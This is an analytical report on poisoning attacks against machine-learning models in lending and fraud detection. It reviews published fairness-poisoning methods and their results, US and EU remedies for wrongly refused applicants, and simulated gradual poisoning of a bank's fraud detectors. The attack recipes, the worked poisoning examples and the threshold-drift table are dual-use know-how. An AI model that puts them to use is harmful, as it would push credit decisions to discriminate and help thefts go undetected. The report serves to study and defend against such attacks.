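Solans and colleagues tested the attack on synthetic data and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Florida that researchers use to predict rearrest, but not on loans. In both cases the attack widened the gap between groups and had a smaller effect on accuracy. Poison designed against logistic regression also worked on support vector machines and naive Bayes, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests. An attacker without the real training data could still widen the gap, but above about 20% poison the results became erratic and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack.

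The gap between the groups can widen without more wrongful refusals. On the synthetic data, it widened because the model wrongly gave the favourable outcome to more people in the advantaged group. The model also wrongly refused slightly fewer people in the disadvantaged group. The same pattern at a lender would directly harm the lender and the people it approved for loans they could not repay. On COMPAS, errors against the disadvantaged group rose as well.

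Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, suggest that an attacker might want to discredit an agency by making its model look unfair, or might profit from biased credit decisions. They propose two attack methods and test both on German Credit, a public dataset of borrowers rated good or bad, with sex as the protected characteristic.

The anchoring attack places poison records close to real ones. If men are the advantaged group, the attacker picks a man with a bad rating and adds similar men rated good, then picks a woman with a good rating and adds similar women rated bad. In the experiments, the added records started as copies of the target's record with only the rating reversed, much like Alparslan's copied applicants. The attacker then adjusted any that an anomaly detector would have rejected. The attacker can choose the target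 at random, or choose the person with the largest number of similar neighbours to affect more people.

The influence attack instead moves the poison records step by step to increase this quantity:

$$\ell_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i - \bar{z})\,d(x_i)$$

The first term is the model's ordinary error. In the second, $z_i$ marks person $i$'s group, $\bar{z}$ is the average of $z_i$, and $d(x_i)$ is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the favourable side. The sum is large when one group lies mostly on the favourable side and the other mostly on the unfavourable side. The attacker sets $\lambda$, the weight on fairness relative to accuracy.

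On the German Credit, COMPAS and drug-use datasets, the influence attack damaged fairness the most. An older attack designed only to reduce accuracy did so very effectively but affected fairness much less.

### Lenders that already enforce fairness

A lender can try to prevent discrimination by training its model under a fairness constraint, such as a requirement that error rates for men and women differ by at most one percentage point on the training data. However, this constraint can make the model more vulnerable to poisoning.

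Suppose a file of 10,000 loans contains only 50 defaults by women. If an attacker adds 50 more such records, the file grows by 0.5%, but the added records make up half of that subgroup. They may have little effect on an ordinary model. However, a model under the constraint must have the same error rate on those 100 records as on men who defaulted, which may require misclassifying many other people.

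Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found this pattern in the COMPAS dataset, with race as the protected characteristic. Their most effective attack put most of the poisoned records in the smallest subgroup. In one version, the attacker could only choose which genuine records to add, without changing any figure or label. An employee who selects past loans for a training file could do the same, and checking each loan against the ledger would not reveal the attack, because every record is true.

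The table shows the equalized-odds gap on clean test data before and after the attacker poisoned the training data by adding genuine records, equal in number to 10% of the clean ones. The attack on the unconstrained model was an earlier one designed for such models.

| Largest gap allowed on training data | Test gap without poison | Test gap with poison |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
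| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The models meant to be the most equal had the largest disparities after poisoning. They also lost accuracy, and when the amount of poisoned data equaled 20% of the clean data, they were little more accurate than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. A lender would be unlikely to use such a model.

The effect may not always be so large. In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, Van, Du and colleagues (2021) ran Chang and colleagues' sampling attack on COMPAS with a different type of model. With no gap allowed in training, the test gap reached 0.156, whereas Chang and colleagues had measured 0.25 or 0.53, depending on the version of the attack.

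The result also depends on the fairness standard. Under an equalized odds constraint with a limit of 0.05, the sampling attack by Van and colleagues raised the gap from 0.082 to 0.185. With the same limit on statistical parity, the gap rose only from 0.095 to 0.099. Both teams had first removed the hardest-to-classify records from the clean and test data, and real loan data are rarely so easy to classify. After this removal, Van and colleagues' unpoisoned model was right about 95% of the time under equalized odds.

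Another approach removes group information before any classifier uses the data. In fair representation learning, a neural network turns each record into a list of numbers meant to contain no information about the person's group. In *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked four such methods. Their attacker leaves labels unchanged and alters a few other figures, within the range found in clean records, so that the two groups' lists differ more. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded with as little as 5% of the training data poisoned, against a model that the attacker knew completely.

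### Making group membership decide the outcome

The most extreme result is a model that approves everyone in one group and refuses everyone in the other, which gives a statistical parity difference (SPD) of 1. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) introduces the Proportional Fairness Attack, which is designed to push a model towards this result.

Suppose an attacker wants a lender's model to approve men and refuse women. The attacker trains a substitute model and finds the men it refuses and the women it approves. The attacker then copies their figures into new records, labels the men "repaid" and the women "defaulted", retrains and repeats. In each round, a formula estimates whether adding men or women would widen the gap more. Because the method needs only the model's predictions, it also works on decision trees, which the gradual adjustments used in other attacks cannot handle directly.

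A proof for naive Bayes, a simple classifier, explains why this should work. For each possible label *y*, naive Bayes calculates a score and picks the label with the higher one:

$$P(Y=y)\cdot P(S=s \mid Y=y)\cdot \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(X_i=x_i \mid Y=y)$$

The three factors are how common the label is, how common the applicant's group is among people with that label, and how common each of the applicant's *K* other features is among those people. The attacker adds records so that the two labels end up equally common, and the first factor then favours neither. If the poison records' other features are unrelated to their labels, those features gradually stop mattering too. The group factor remains, and it grows without limit as the attacker adds records.

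How fast it grows is another matter. Take 1,000 past loans, half repaid and half defaulted, with men holding 300 of the repaid loans and 200 of the defaulted ones. Being a man multiplies the odds of a "repaid" prediction by 300/200 = 1.5. Now add *k* men labelled "repaid" and *k* women labelled "defaulted". The multiplier becomes (300 + *k*)/200:

| Poison records added | Multiplier for men |
|---|---|
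| 0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 19,400 | 50 |

Adding poison records equal to a tenth of the clean data barely changes the multiplier. Even with as many poison records as clean ones, the lender would still refuse a man whose other features put the odds at five to one against him. Chan and Tong prove that some number of poison records is always enough for naive Bayes, but their proof assumes the attacker can add unlimited records and gives no useful upper bound on how many are needed.

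### The German Credit results

Chan and Tong tested four kinds of model on German Credit, adding as many poison records as there were clean ones. They also reran the anchoring attack with the same number of poison records. The table shows how each attack changed SPD and accuracy. For the anchoring attack, it shows the random version selected for the most unfairness.

| Model | SPD, new attack | Accuracy, new attack | SPD, anchoring | Accuracy, anchoring |
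|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.782 | −0.235 | +0.372 | −0.065 |
| Decision tree | +0.637 | −0.215 | −0.041 | −0.100 |
| Naive Bayes | +0.273 | −0.410 | +0.046 | −0.065 |
| Nearest neighbours | +0.152 | −0.185 | −0.083 | −0.015 |

For logistic regression, the gap between the groups widened by 78 percentage points. For naive Bayes, the model the proof covers, the gap changed much less and accuracy fell by 41 percentage points, so we can infer little from the proof's guarantee about poisoning budgets of this size.

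The paper also reports an "EOD" for each model, but these figures are not comparable with those of Mehrabi and colleagues. Mehrabi and colleagues use the abbreviation for equality of opportunity, which is measured only among people who deserve the favourable outcome, while Chan and Tong use it for equalized odds and take the larger of two gaps.

Readers can also easily misread who is being harmed. Chan and Tong give the label 1 to 29.87% of their German Credit training records and call the group with more 1s "advantaged". They don't define the label, but it almost certainly means "bad", because about 30% of the borrowers in the public file have bad credit. The "advantaged" group would then be the one with the worse credit record. It has 255 of the 800 training records, which suggests that it is the women, a minority in the file.

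The size of the gap is the same under either coding, because refusing 78 more people in every 100 is the same as approving 78 fewer. But if 1 means bad credit, the direction reverses, and the attack pushes the model to refuse the "advantaged" group and approve the other.

### Would anyone notice?

In the German Credit experiment in the table, the attacker added 800 crafted records to 800 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 50%. At that rate, the file of a lender with 50,000 past loans would double in size between one model and the next. An attack of this size does not fit Chan and Tong's description of the attack as stealthy if nobody monitors fairness, or the "small fraction" of crafted records mentioned in their abstract.

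The loss of accuracy would be just as visible. Rating every borrower in the file as good would be correct about 70% of the time. To stay above that after losing 23.5 points, the clean logistic regression would have needed more than 93.5% accuracy, far more than models usually achieve on this file.

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when sex predicts repayment poorly. Based on the shares that Chan and Tong report, a model that decided only by sex, favoring the same sex as the attack, would be right for 492 of the 800 training records, or 61.5%. A lender that compared such a model with the simplest possible rule would reject the model even without measuring fairness.

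The older attack, anchoring, was weaker but better hidden. On logistic regression, it raised SPD by 0.057 for each point of accuracy lost, compared with 0.033 for the new attack. Chan and Tong did not compare their method with the influence attack, the stronger of the two attacks that Mehrabi and colleagues proposed. They also tested 100 candidate poison sets on held-out records and kept the best, but they describe only one split of the data, into training and test records. If they used the same records to choose the poison set and to measure its effect, the reported effects are somewhat inflated.

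A realistic attacker would have a smaller budget. Chan and Tong show results for smaller budgets only in charts, where their attack generally damaged fairness more than anchoring did. Van and colleagues give figures for COMPAS with an equalized-odds limit of 0.07. Without poison, the test gap was 0.086 and accuracy was 94.9%. The table shows the results of their sampling attack, with poison measured as a share of the clean records.

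| Poison | Test gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.086 | 88.2% |
| 5% | 0.082 | 82.1% |
| 10% | 0.116 | 80.9% |
| 15% | 0.134 | 79.9% |

At the two smallest budgets, accuracy fell sharply and the gap did not grow, which is the opposite of what a stealthy fairness attack would do. But this version of the attack put 80% of its weight on reducing accuracy. At 10% poison, a version aimed entirely at reducing fairness raised the gap to 0.164 and left accuracy slightly higher, at 83.3%.

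The case of the part-time workers shows how a small attack could still make a lender discriminate. Poisoning 22 records in a file of 50,000 raised SPD by 0.2, because the lender judged the group separately and the group's default rate was already near the threshold. Accuracy measured on all 50,000 past loans would fall by less than two points. For an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, finding a vulnerable group made up mostly of women may be more practical than turning the whole model against women.

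### What can German Credit say about a modern lender?

German Credit contains 1,000 borrowers. The usual split leaves 200 for testing, and about 64 of them belong to the smaller group, so one changed decision in that group moves SPD by almost 0.016. If a model approved around 70% of each group, chance alone would typically shift SPD by about 0.07. An increase of 0.782 is far too large to be chance, but the 0.046 increase for anchoring on naive Bayes could be.

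The file also has a larger share of bad borrowers than a typical loan book. About three in ten have bad credit, whereas only 4% to 8% of borrowers default in the example lender's groups. That lender considers even a 6% risk too high, so its threshold for refusing applicants is lower than that of a model trained on the file. The lower threshold might make it easier to get a protected group refused and harder to get one approved, but none of these experiments tested that.

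The most important difference may be that the models in both German Credit studies could use sex directly, which the law forbids many lenders to do. Without that column, an attacker could not simply teach the model that women default. The attacker would have to use features that differ between men and women, such as part-time work, and would probably affect many men too. How much more poisoned data this would take is an open question.

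Researchers can therefore use German Credit to show that an attack works on a real mix of loan features, and to compare how much damage two attacks do under equal conditions. A bank with millions of records still couldn't learn from those results how many false records an attack would take, or whether its validation team would catch them.

### Adding records to help a group

The same method could also help people whom a lender wrongly refuses. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) call such tools Protective Optimization Technologies. People affected by a system use them to change the data it receives so that it treats them better, without needing the operator's cooperation.

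Their argument starts from a weakness in most work on fairness, which expects the operator to fix the problem. A lender may not know about a harm, may not be able to afford a remedy, or may profit from leaving things as they are. The people affected know what the system does to them and don't depend on the lender's goodwill. Kulynych and colleagues write their task as:

$$\min_{x'}\;\{\,C(x \to x'),\; -B(\theta^*)\,\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; U(x', \theta)$$

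Here $x$ is the data the lender would have received and $x'$ is the data after people have acted. These people want the cost of the change, $C$, to be low and their benefit, $B$, to be high. The lender chooses the model $\theta^*$ that maximises its gain, $U$, on the changed data. A poisoning attacker solves the same problem with a different goal.

One of the paper's two case studies concerns Leonia, a New Jersey town where the navigation app Waze sent drivers through local streets to avoid a busy highway. The researchers calculated which streets the town should slow down. If the town could add up to 25% to the time needed to drive along any street, Waze would send drivers through only once highway traffic had slowed to 26 miles per hour, instead of 31. In the other case study, on credit scoring, people add loan records so that the lender's next model wrongly refuses fewer members of a group.

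With the 6% lender, the 4% group might regain approval for 720 dollars. After the attack with 22 invented defaults, the group has 62 recorded defaults in 1,022 loans. If its members took out and repaid 12 more loans, at a cost of 60 dollars each, the recorded rate would fall just below 6% and the lender would approve the group again. Then 384 of the next 400 applicants would get loans they could repay.

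But the lender is refusing the group, so its members can't take out the loans they need. They would have to act before the refusals began, or borrow from another lender whose records reach the same file. The people who pay may also not be the ones who benefit, because people who contributed nothing can apply once the rate has fallen. That makes such a campaign hard to organise, especially among people with little money.

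A more serious objection is that the method works equally well when the refusals are justified. The group with the 8% default rate could get itself approved with 334 repaid loans, for about 20,000 dollars. If the next 400 applicants still defaulted at the old rate, 32 of them would have debts they could not pay. All 334 records would be true, but they would come from people who had organised to repay, so they would be weak evidence of how ordinary applicants behave. Supporters would therefore need good evidence that the lender's estimate is wrong before trying to change it, but outsiders rarely have the lender's data.

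In a linear model, the added records would also raise the scores of similar people, some of whom may be poor risks. If the lender loses money on them, it may raise prices for everyone or tighten its threshold, which would hurt applicants near the cutoff most.

The lender could also filter out the added loans. Kulynych and colleagues see some value even in this response, because an operator that fights such a campaign reveals its interest in keeping things as they are. A bank could reply that it has to remove coordinated records whatever their purpose, since a fraud ring could also take out loans and repay every one to prepare a backdoor.

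## Can a wrongly refused applicant find the error and have it put right?

Suppose one of the 384 good applicants whom the 6% lender refused started her current job eighteen months ago. The lender groups her with other people who have been in their jobs for less than two years. An attacker has added 22 fake defaults to that group's records, raising the group's default rate from 4% to 6.07%. The lender's records of her own income, debts and payment history are correct. She knows only that the lender approved a colleague with similar finances last year and has now refused her.

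The law gives a wrongly refused applicant several ways to challenge the refusal, but most of them concern information about her, and the false information is about other people.

### The reasons in the letter

In the US, refusing credit is an "adverse action", as is worsening the terms of existing credit. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), requires the lender to notify the applicant in writing. The lender must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can have them within 30 days if she asks within 60 days, according to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to name the bureau, give the score it used and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute it.

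Regulation B, published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires a lender to give a refused applicant the principal reasons for its decision. Saying only that her score was too low is not enough. Her letter might give "length of employment" as the reason.

That reason is true, because the lender did refuse her over her eighteen months in the job. In its official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB requires the stated reasons to match the factors the scoring system actually used, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can leave out the 6.07% default rate and the loans behind it. The lender has then met its duty in full without giving her any hint that something is wrong.

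The letter does help her in one way. If she waits six months, she will leave the group and the lender may approve her, but she would be waiting because of 22 loans that never existed.

### Disputing a file that is correct

She might next check her credit file. The FCRA lets consumers dispute any item in their own file, and the bureau must then investigate free of charge within 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information in the meantime. The bureau would find nothing to correct in her file.

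If the invented loans carry real people's names, those people could dispute them, and one successful dispute might be enough to end the refusals. With one of the 22 invented loans removed, the group would have 61 defaults in 1,021 loans, or 5.97%, and the lender would go back to approving everyone in it. But a correction at the bureau has no effect until it reaches the lender's copy of the data and the lender rebuilds its model. The people entitled to dispute the loans also have no reason to know about the applicants who depend on them to do so.

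Disputes often fail even when the error is in the consumer's own file. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, describes how the company handled about 765,000 disputes a month. For most disputes over debts, Equifax reduced the complaint to one or two numeric codes and sent them, with any documents it had accepted, to the firm that had reported the debt, which replied with a two-digit code. In the vast majority of cases, Equifax accepted the answer without review, even when it held contrary evidence. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying these findings.

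This procedure would suit an attacker who controls the firm that reports the loans, because Equifax would have asked the attacker whether the false record was true. According to the CFPB, even a deleted debt could return to a file if a different firm reported it, because Equifax's matching rules looked for nearly identical entries.

### A claim of discrimination

If most people in her group are women, the refusals fall mainly on women, as they did in the case of the part-time workers. (Those workers might also have a separate claim, because Regulation B bars lenders from discounting income on the ground that it comes from part-time work.)

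Until July 2026, a wrongly refused applicant could have relied on Regulation B's "effects test", also known as disparate impact. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that, under this test, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group was unlawful, whatever the lender intended, unless it served a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less discriminatory way.

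The 6% lender would have cited the group's default rate in its defense. The applicant's lawyers could then have asked for the loan records behind that figure, and comparing them with the lender's ledger would have exposed the invented ones. The effects test was therefore one of the few remedies that gave an outsider a reason to examine other people's records.

The CFPB removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports. Regulation B had contained the test since 1977. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critique from a consumer-law organisation, links the change to an April 2025 executive order to eliminate disparate impact from agencies' regulations and enforcement.

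The CFPB argues that ECOA contains no language about the effects of a practice, and that the old rule rested only on the legislative history of amendments from 1976. Courts may not agree, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls the question unclear. The change also does not affect other statutes. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* notes that the Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so a refused applicant would have a better case over a mortgage than over a car loan.

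ECOA still prohibits intentional discrimination, including the use of a neutral factor as a proxy for sex or race. This rule is a poor fit for poisoning because the lender did not choose this group, even if an attacker chose it because most of its members are women. If the attacker worked for the lender, a court would have to decide whether the employee's intent counted as the lender's.

### What happened to people with wrong scores in 2022

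No known court case has tested these remedies against a poisoned credit model. The closest documented parallel is from 2022, when Equifax gave lenders wrong scores for people whose credit files were correct. This was a mistake rather than poisoning, since nobody attacked the company or tampered with training data.

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. Some scoring models use facts that depend on the date, such as whether a borrower has been 60 days late on a credit card. The new code calculated these from a fixed date instead of the current one, so sound scoring formulas received wrong inputs. Equifax corrected the code on 8 April. The CFPB reports that, by Equifax's own count, more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

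Most wrong scores probably changed no decision. Three members of Congress, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, wrote to Equifax that one large bank had found errors for 18% of its applicants, but that the average shift was only 8 points (U.S. Senate, 2022). Equifax said that "only a small number" of people might have received a different decision. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have received worse offers.

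Nydia Jenkins, a Florida woman who sued Equifax, says she was one of them. According to the *Jenkins v. Equifax Complaint*, she was preapproved for a car loan in January 2022, but the dealer refused her in early April, and her refusal letter showed a score that was wrong by 130 points. The Independent, citing the lawsuit, reported that she took another loan that cost $150 more a month. The case ended in a settlement without a ruling on these allegations.

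Equifax reportedly began to warn lenders about the wrong credit scores in May, but it did not tell consumers, and the error became widely known only when the press reported it in August. KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers* reports that Equifax declined to comment when asked how people could find out whether their scores had been wrong. The company publicly advised consumers to contact their lender. A dispute would have been useless because the company maintained that the error had not affected any information in credit reports, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026).

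Some lenders offered to reprice loans or let refused applicants reapply. By then interest rates had risen, so those who reapplied could not get terms as good as they should have been offered the first time.

Compensation took much longer. The CFPB's January 2025 order, which covered the disputes as well as the scores, required Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty into the Bureau's own penalty fund. In August 2026 Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle the class action, still denying liability. The class has about four million members, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

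Under the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), everyone who files a valid claim receives an equal share of what remains after legal fees and costs. Each would get less than 25 dollars if all four million people claimed, and less than 250 if one in ten did. Jenkins's alleged loss was 1,800 dollars a year. According to Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting*, the court has set the final hearing for 22 January 2027, nearly five years after the wrong scores went out.

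The applicant refused by the 6% lender would have more trouble spotting the error than Jenkins, who could see a wrong number in her letter. The applicant's letter would show a correct bureau score, because the fault lay in the lender's own model.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

An applicant in the EU starts with stronger rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender can still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, the applicant explicitly consents or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the applicant can give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene.

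In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the argument that bureaus only supply a score and the lender decides. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under the ruling, a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it enters into or ends a contract. An applicant can therefore turn to the bureau as well as the lender, which matters if the poisoned model belongs to the bureau.

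The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled what a credit-scoring company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

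For the applicant at the 6% lender, that explanation would be "with two years in your job, we would have approved you". It would be easy to understand and would accurately describe the poisoned model. A person who reviewed the decision at her request would see the same default rate and probably agree with the refusal.

A disclosure proposed earlier in the Austrian case would have helped her more. A court-appointed expert suggested that Dun & Bradstreet hand over a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's own. If a lender had just retrained its model on poisoned data, a similar list covering the old and new models would show people with short job histories being approved until a certain day and refused from then on.

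The CJEU did not order the company to give CK such a list. It ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't rule out access to trade secrets from the outset, as Austrian law had done.

This procedure can put other people's records in front of someone able to check them. It is less certain that it covers the training data, because the ruling concerned how a company used CK's data to score her, and a lender could argue that the loans used to build its model are a different matter. The applicant would also need patience. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that decision.

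### Poisoning in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, the developer's safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data, which the article calls data poisoning.

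"Where appropriate" gives developers considerable discretion, and the Act doesn't specify how many false records a model must withstand. The duty falls on the company that develops the system, and authorities enforce it. It does not entitle a refused applicant to inspect the training data or to have her application decided again.

In any case, she could not rely on it yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force that July, postponed them for credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

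### Who is liable?

The attacker is the most obviously at fault, but may be impossible to identify or unable to pay damages. A refused applicant also has to discover the attack before she can sue anyone for it.

If a data vendor supplied the 22 loans, the lender can probably claim against the vendor under their contract for the 8,000 dollars of profit it lost by refusing 400 applicants. The applicants were harmed more than the lender, but they would find it harder to claim because they have no contract with the vendor.

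A credit bureau owes consumers more, because the FCRA requires it to follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of information about the person in a report. The CFPB found that Equifax had broken this duty by giving out wrong scores, although the underlying reports were right. Someone whose bureau score suffered because of poisoned training data could make the same argument. The bureau could reasonably reply that Equifax agreed to the order and later settled, so neither produced a court judgment on the point. It could also reply that the law requires only reasonable procedures, so a bureau that took sensible precautions and still fell victim to an attack might not be liable.

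A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant because of poisoned data may not have broken any US law. It has to give its true reasons and must not discriminate, but it has no general duty to lend to people who would repay. The CFPB could try to treat careless use of poisoned data as an unfair practice, as it did with Equifax's faulty code. It would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. The regulator would bring the case, not the applicant, and the Equifax penalty shows that the money need not go to the people who were harmed.

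In the EU, a wrongly refused applicant could claim compensation from the lender under the GDPR if the lender's breach of the regulation caused her loss. The lender is not liable if it proves that it was in no way responsible. It would blame the attacker, and she would reply that the lender had failed to check or protect its data. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, are unlikely to help her. They compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a refused loan.

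### Repairing the data, the model and the decisions

Even a lender that accepts responsibility has three separate things to repair. One is its data, where it has to find and remove the false loans from every copy. Another Equifax error from March 2022 shows how long that can take. It duplicated debts in 46,400 credit files, and although the company corrected the code on 12 April, it was still removing the duplicates in November.

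The old model keeps refusing people until the lender replaces it. Before training a new one, the lender must delete any labels that the old model predicted for refused applicants.

Past decisions are the hardest to repair. Equifax could run the correct code on the old data and see whose scores changed, and the settlement uses that analysis to define the class. The 6% lender would need a clean model and the original applications to do the same. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications for only 25 months, so if the poisoning goes undetected for three years, the lender may no longer have the records it needs to identify whom to contact.

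With the list, the lender would know that it had wrongly refused 400 people, but not which 384 of them would have repaid. It could reasonably offer all 400 a new decision, because it would have approved them all without the attack. Some will have changed jobs or taken on other debts since, so if the aim is to undo the refusal, the lender should judge them on their circumstances when it refused them. Those who paid more to borrow elsewhere need compensation for the difference, and a new approval doesn't help someone who lost a house to another buyer.

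Finding and correcting the error depends on the lender choosing to contact the applicant. Data breach laws mostly require companies to warn people whose own data an attacker has stolen or altered. Here the attacker never touched the applicant's data, so she may receive no warning.

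## What happens when a fraud detector learns from false data?

A bank may retrain its fraud detector every week to keep up with fraudsters' changing methods, while a lender may rebuild its credit model once a year. An attacker who gets false records into the fraud detector's training data may therefore see the effect within days.

Outsiders can also poison a detector by supplying false examples that it will learn from at its next retraining. Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* that this is easier than altering stored training data, which companies should have protected well. They planted backdoors in insurance models, including a detector of fraudulent car claims. A few added records could be enough to plant a backdoor, but the attack worked well on only one of their two datasets.

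### Where the labels come from

A payment-fraud model scores each payment by comparing the amount, time and recipient with what the customer normally does. If the score crosses the threshold, the bank holds the payment. Otherwise, the bank lets it through and treats it as legitimate in its records unless the customer later reports it or an investigator happens to review it.

The label "legitimate" often means only that nobody has complained. A customer may take weeks to notice a small theft, and by then the bank may have trained several models on the mislabeled payment. The bank could wait for complaints before training on recent payments, but its model would lag behind fraudsters' current methods.

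Labels for money laundering are even less reliable. *AMLgentex* (2025), a paper on software for generating test data, notes that most monitoring systems still follow fixed rules and that each bank sees only its own transactions. Investigators decide which customers to report to the authorities, but a report is only a suspicion. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of laundering through insurers, points out that court-confirmed cases are rare. A model trained on investigators' decisions learns whom they suspected, which may differ from who laundered money.

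Money laundering rarely has a victim who checks a bank statement and complains. If the model misses a launderer, that customer's transfers can stay in the training data labelled as normal for years.

### How small thefts change what looks normal

A very simple fraud detector might hold any transfer larger than three times the average of a customer's last ten accepted transfers. If a customer has made ten transfers of 100 euros, her limit is 300 euros. A thief then takes over her account and makes repeated transfers, each just under the current limit, while she makes none.

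| Theft | Amount | New average | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | €100 | €300 |
| First | €290 | €119 | €357 |
| Second | €350 | €144 | €432 |
| Third | €425 | €176.50 | €529.50 |
| Fourth | €520 | €218.50 | €655.50 |
| Fifth | €650 | €273.50 | €820.50 |

The bank would have held an 800-euro transfer at the start but would now let it through. The customer's own payments would slow this drift by pulling the average back down. If she complained, the drift would end, provided the bank also removed the thefts from her history.

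This detector never retrains, and only the customer's history changes. If a bank also trains a model on the thefts, mislabelled as legitimate, the model's parameters change too, and it may start to miss similar thefts from other customers.

The damage from poisoned data can stay small for a long time and then grow suddenly. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes a 2024 experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which an attacker added a few poisoned records before each retraining. The model misclassified 0.21% of cases after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. If a bank retrained its detector weekly and the detector degraded at the same rate, the bank would see almost nothing wrong for ten weeks. But the experiment used synthetic data with only two features, so a real detector might fail much sooner, much later or not at all.

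### Simulated thefts at an Italian bank

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on an Italian bank's data. They added about 4,200 artificial frauds to about 471,600 real transfers from 2014 and 2015, which brought the share of fraud to about 1%. They then attacked six detectors for two simulated months, retraining each one every week or every two weeks. Training gave recent transfers more weight, so a transfer from six months earlier counted only 37% as much as a new one.

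In each simulation, the attacker controlled the online banking of 30 customers and could watch their payments and send transfers in their names. The attacker chose the amounts and times but not the labels. Before sending a transfer, the attacker tested it on a substitute detector trained on older data from the same bank, and lowered the amount if the substitute flagged it. The substitute flagged about nine in ten planned transfers.

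If the bank's own detector flagged a transfer, the bank put the account on hold and the attacker lost that victim. Otherwise, the bank stored the transfer as legitimate and trained the detector on it, and the attacker tried larger sums. An undetected transfer therefore both evaded the detector and poisoned its training data.

The table shows the money stolen by the greediest of three strategies, with retraining every two weeks. The last column adds the paper's countermeasure.

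| Detector | Attacker knows nothing about it | Attacker knows everything | Attacker knows nothing, countermeasure in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | €347,093 | €4,330 |
| Random forest plus anomaly detector | €62,549 | €279,612 | €54,517 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €871,092 | €36,243 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | €264,530 | €468,046 | €0 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €488,120 | €151,071 |
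| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €1,029,231 | €30,637 |

An attacker with full knowledge was never caught. An attacker without full knowledge eventually lost between 53% and 91% of the victims, depending on the detector and strategy, but often after taking a lot of money. Knowing which features the bank used and how often it retrained did not consistently help the attacker.

The attack also needed few records. Against the support vector machine, the attacker with no knowledge got about 113 transfers through, or 0.024% of all transfers in the data, averaging about 3,100 euros each. Those records would make up an even smaller share of a larger bank's training data, but that would not protect the 30 victims' own histories, because the detector compares each customer mainly with her own past behavior.

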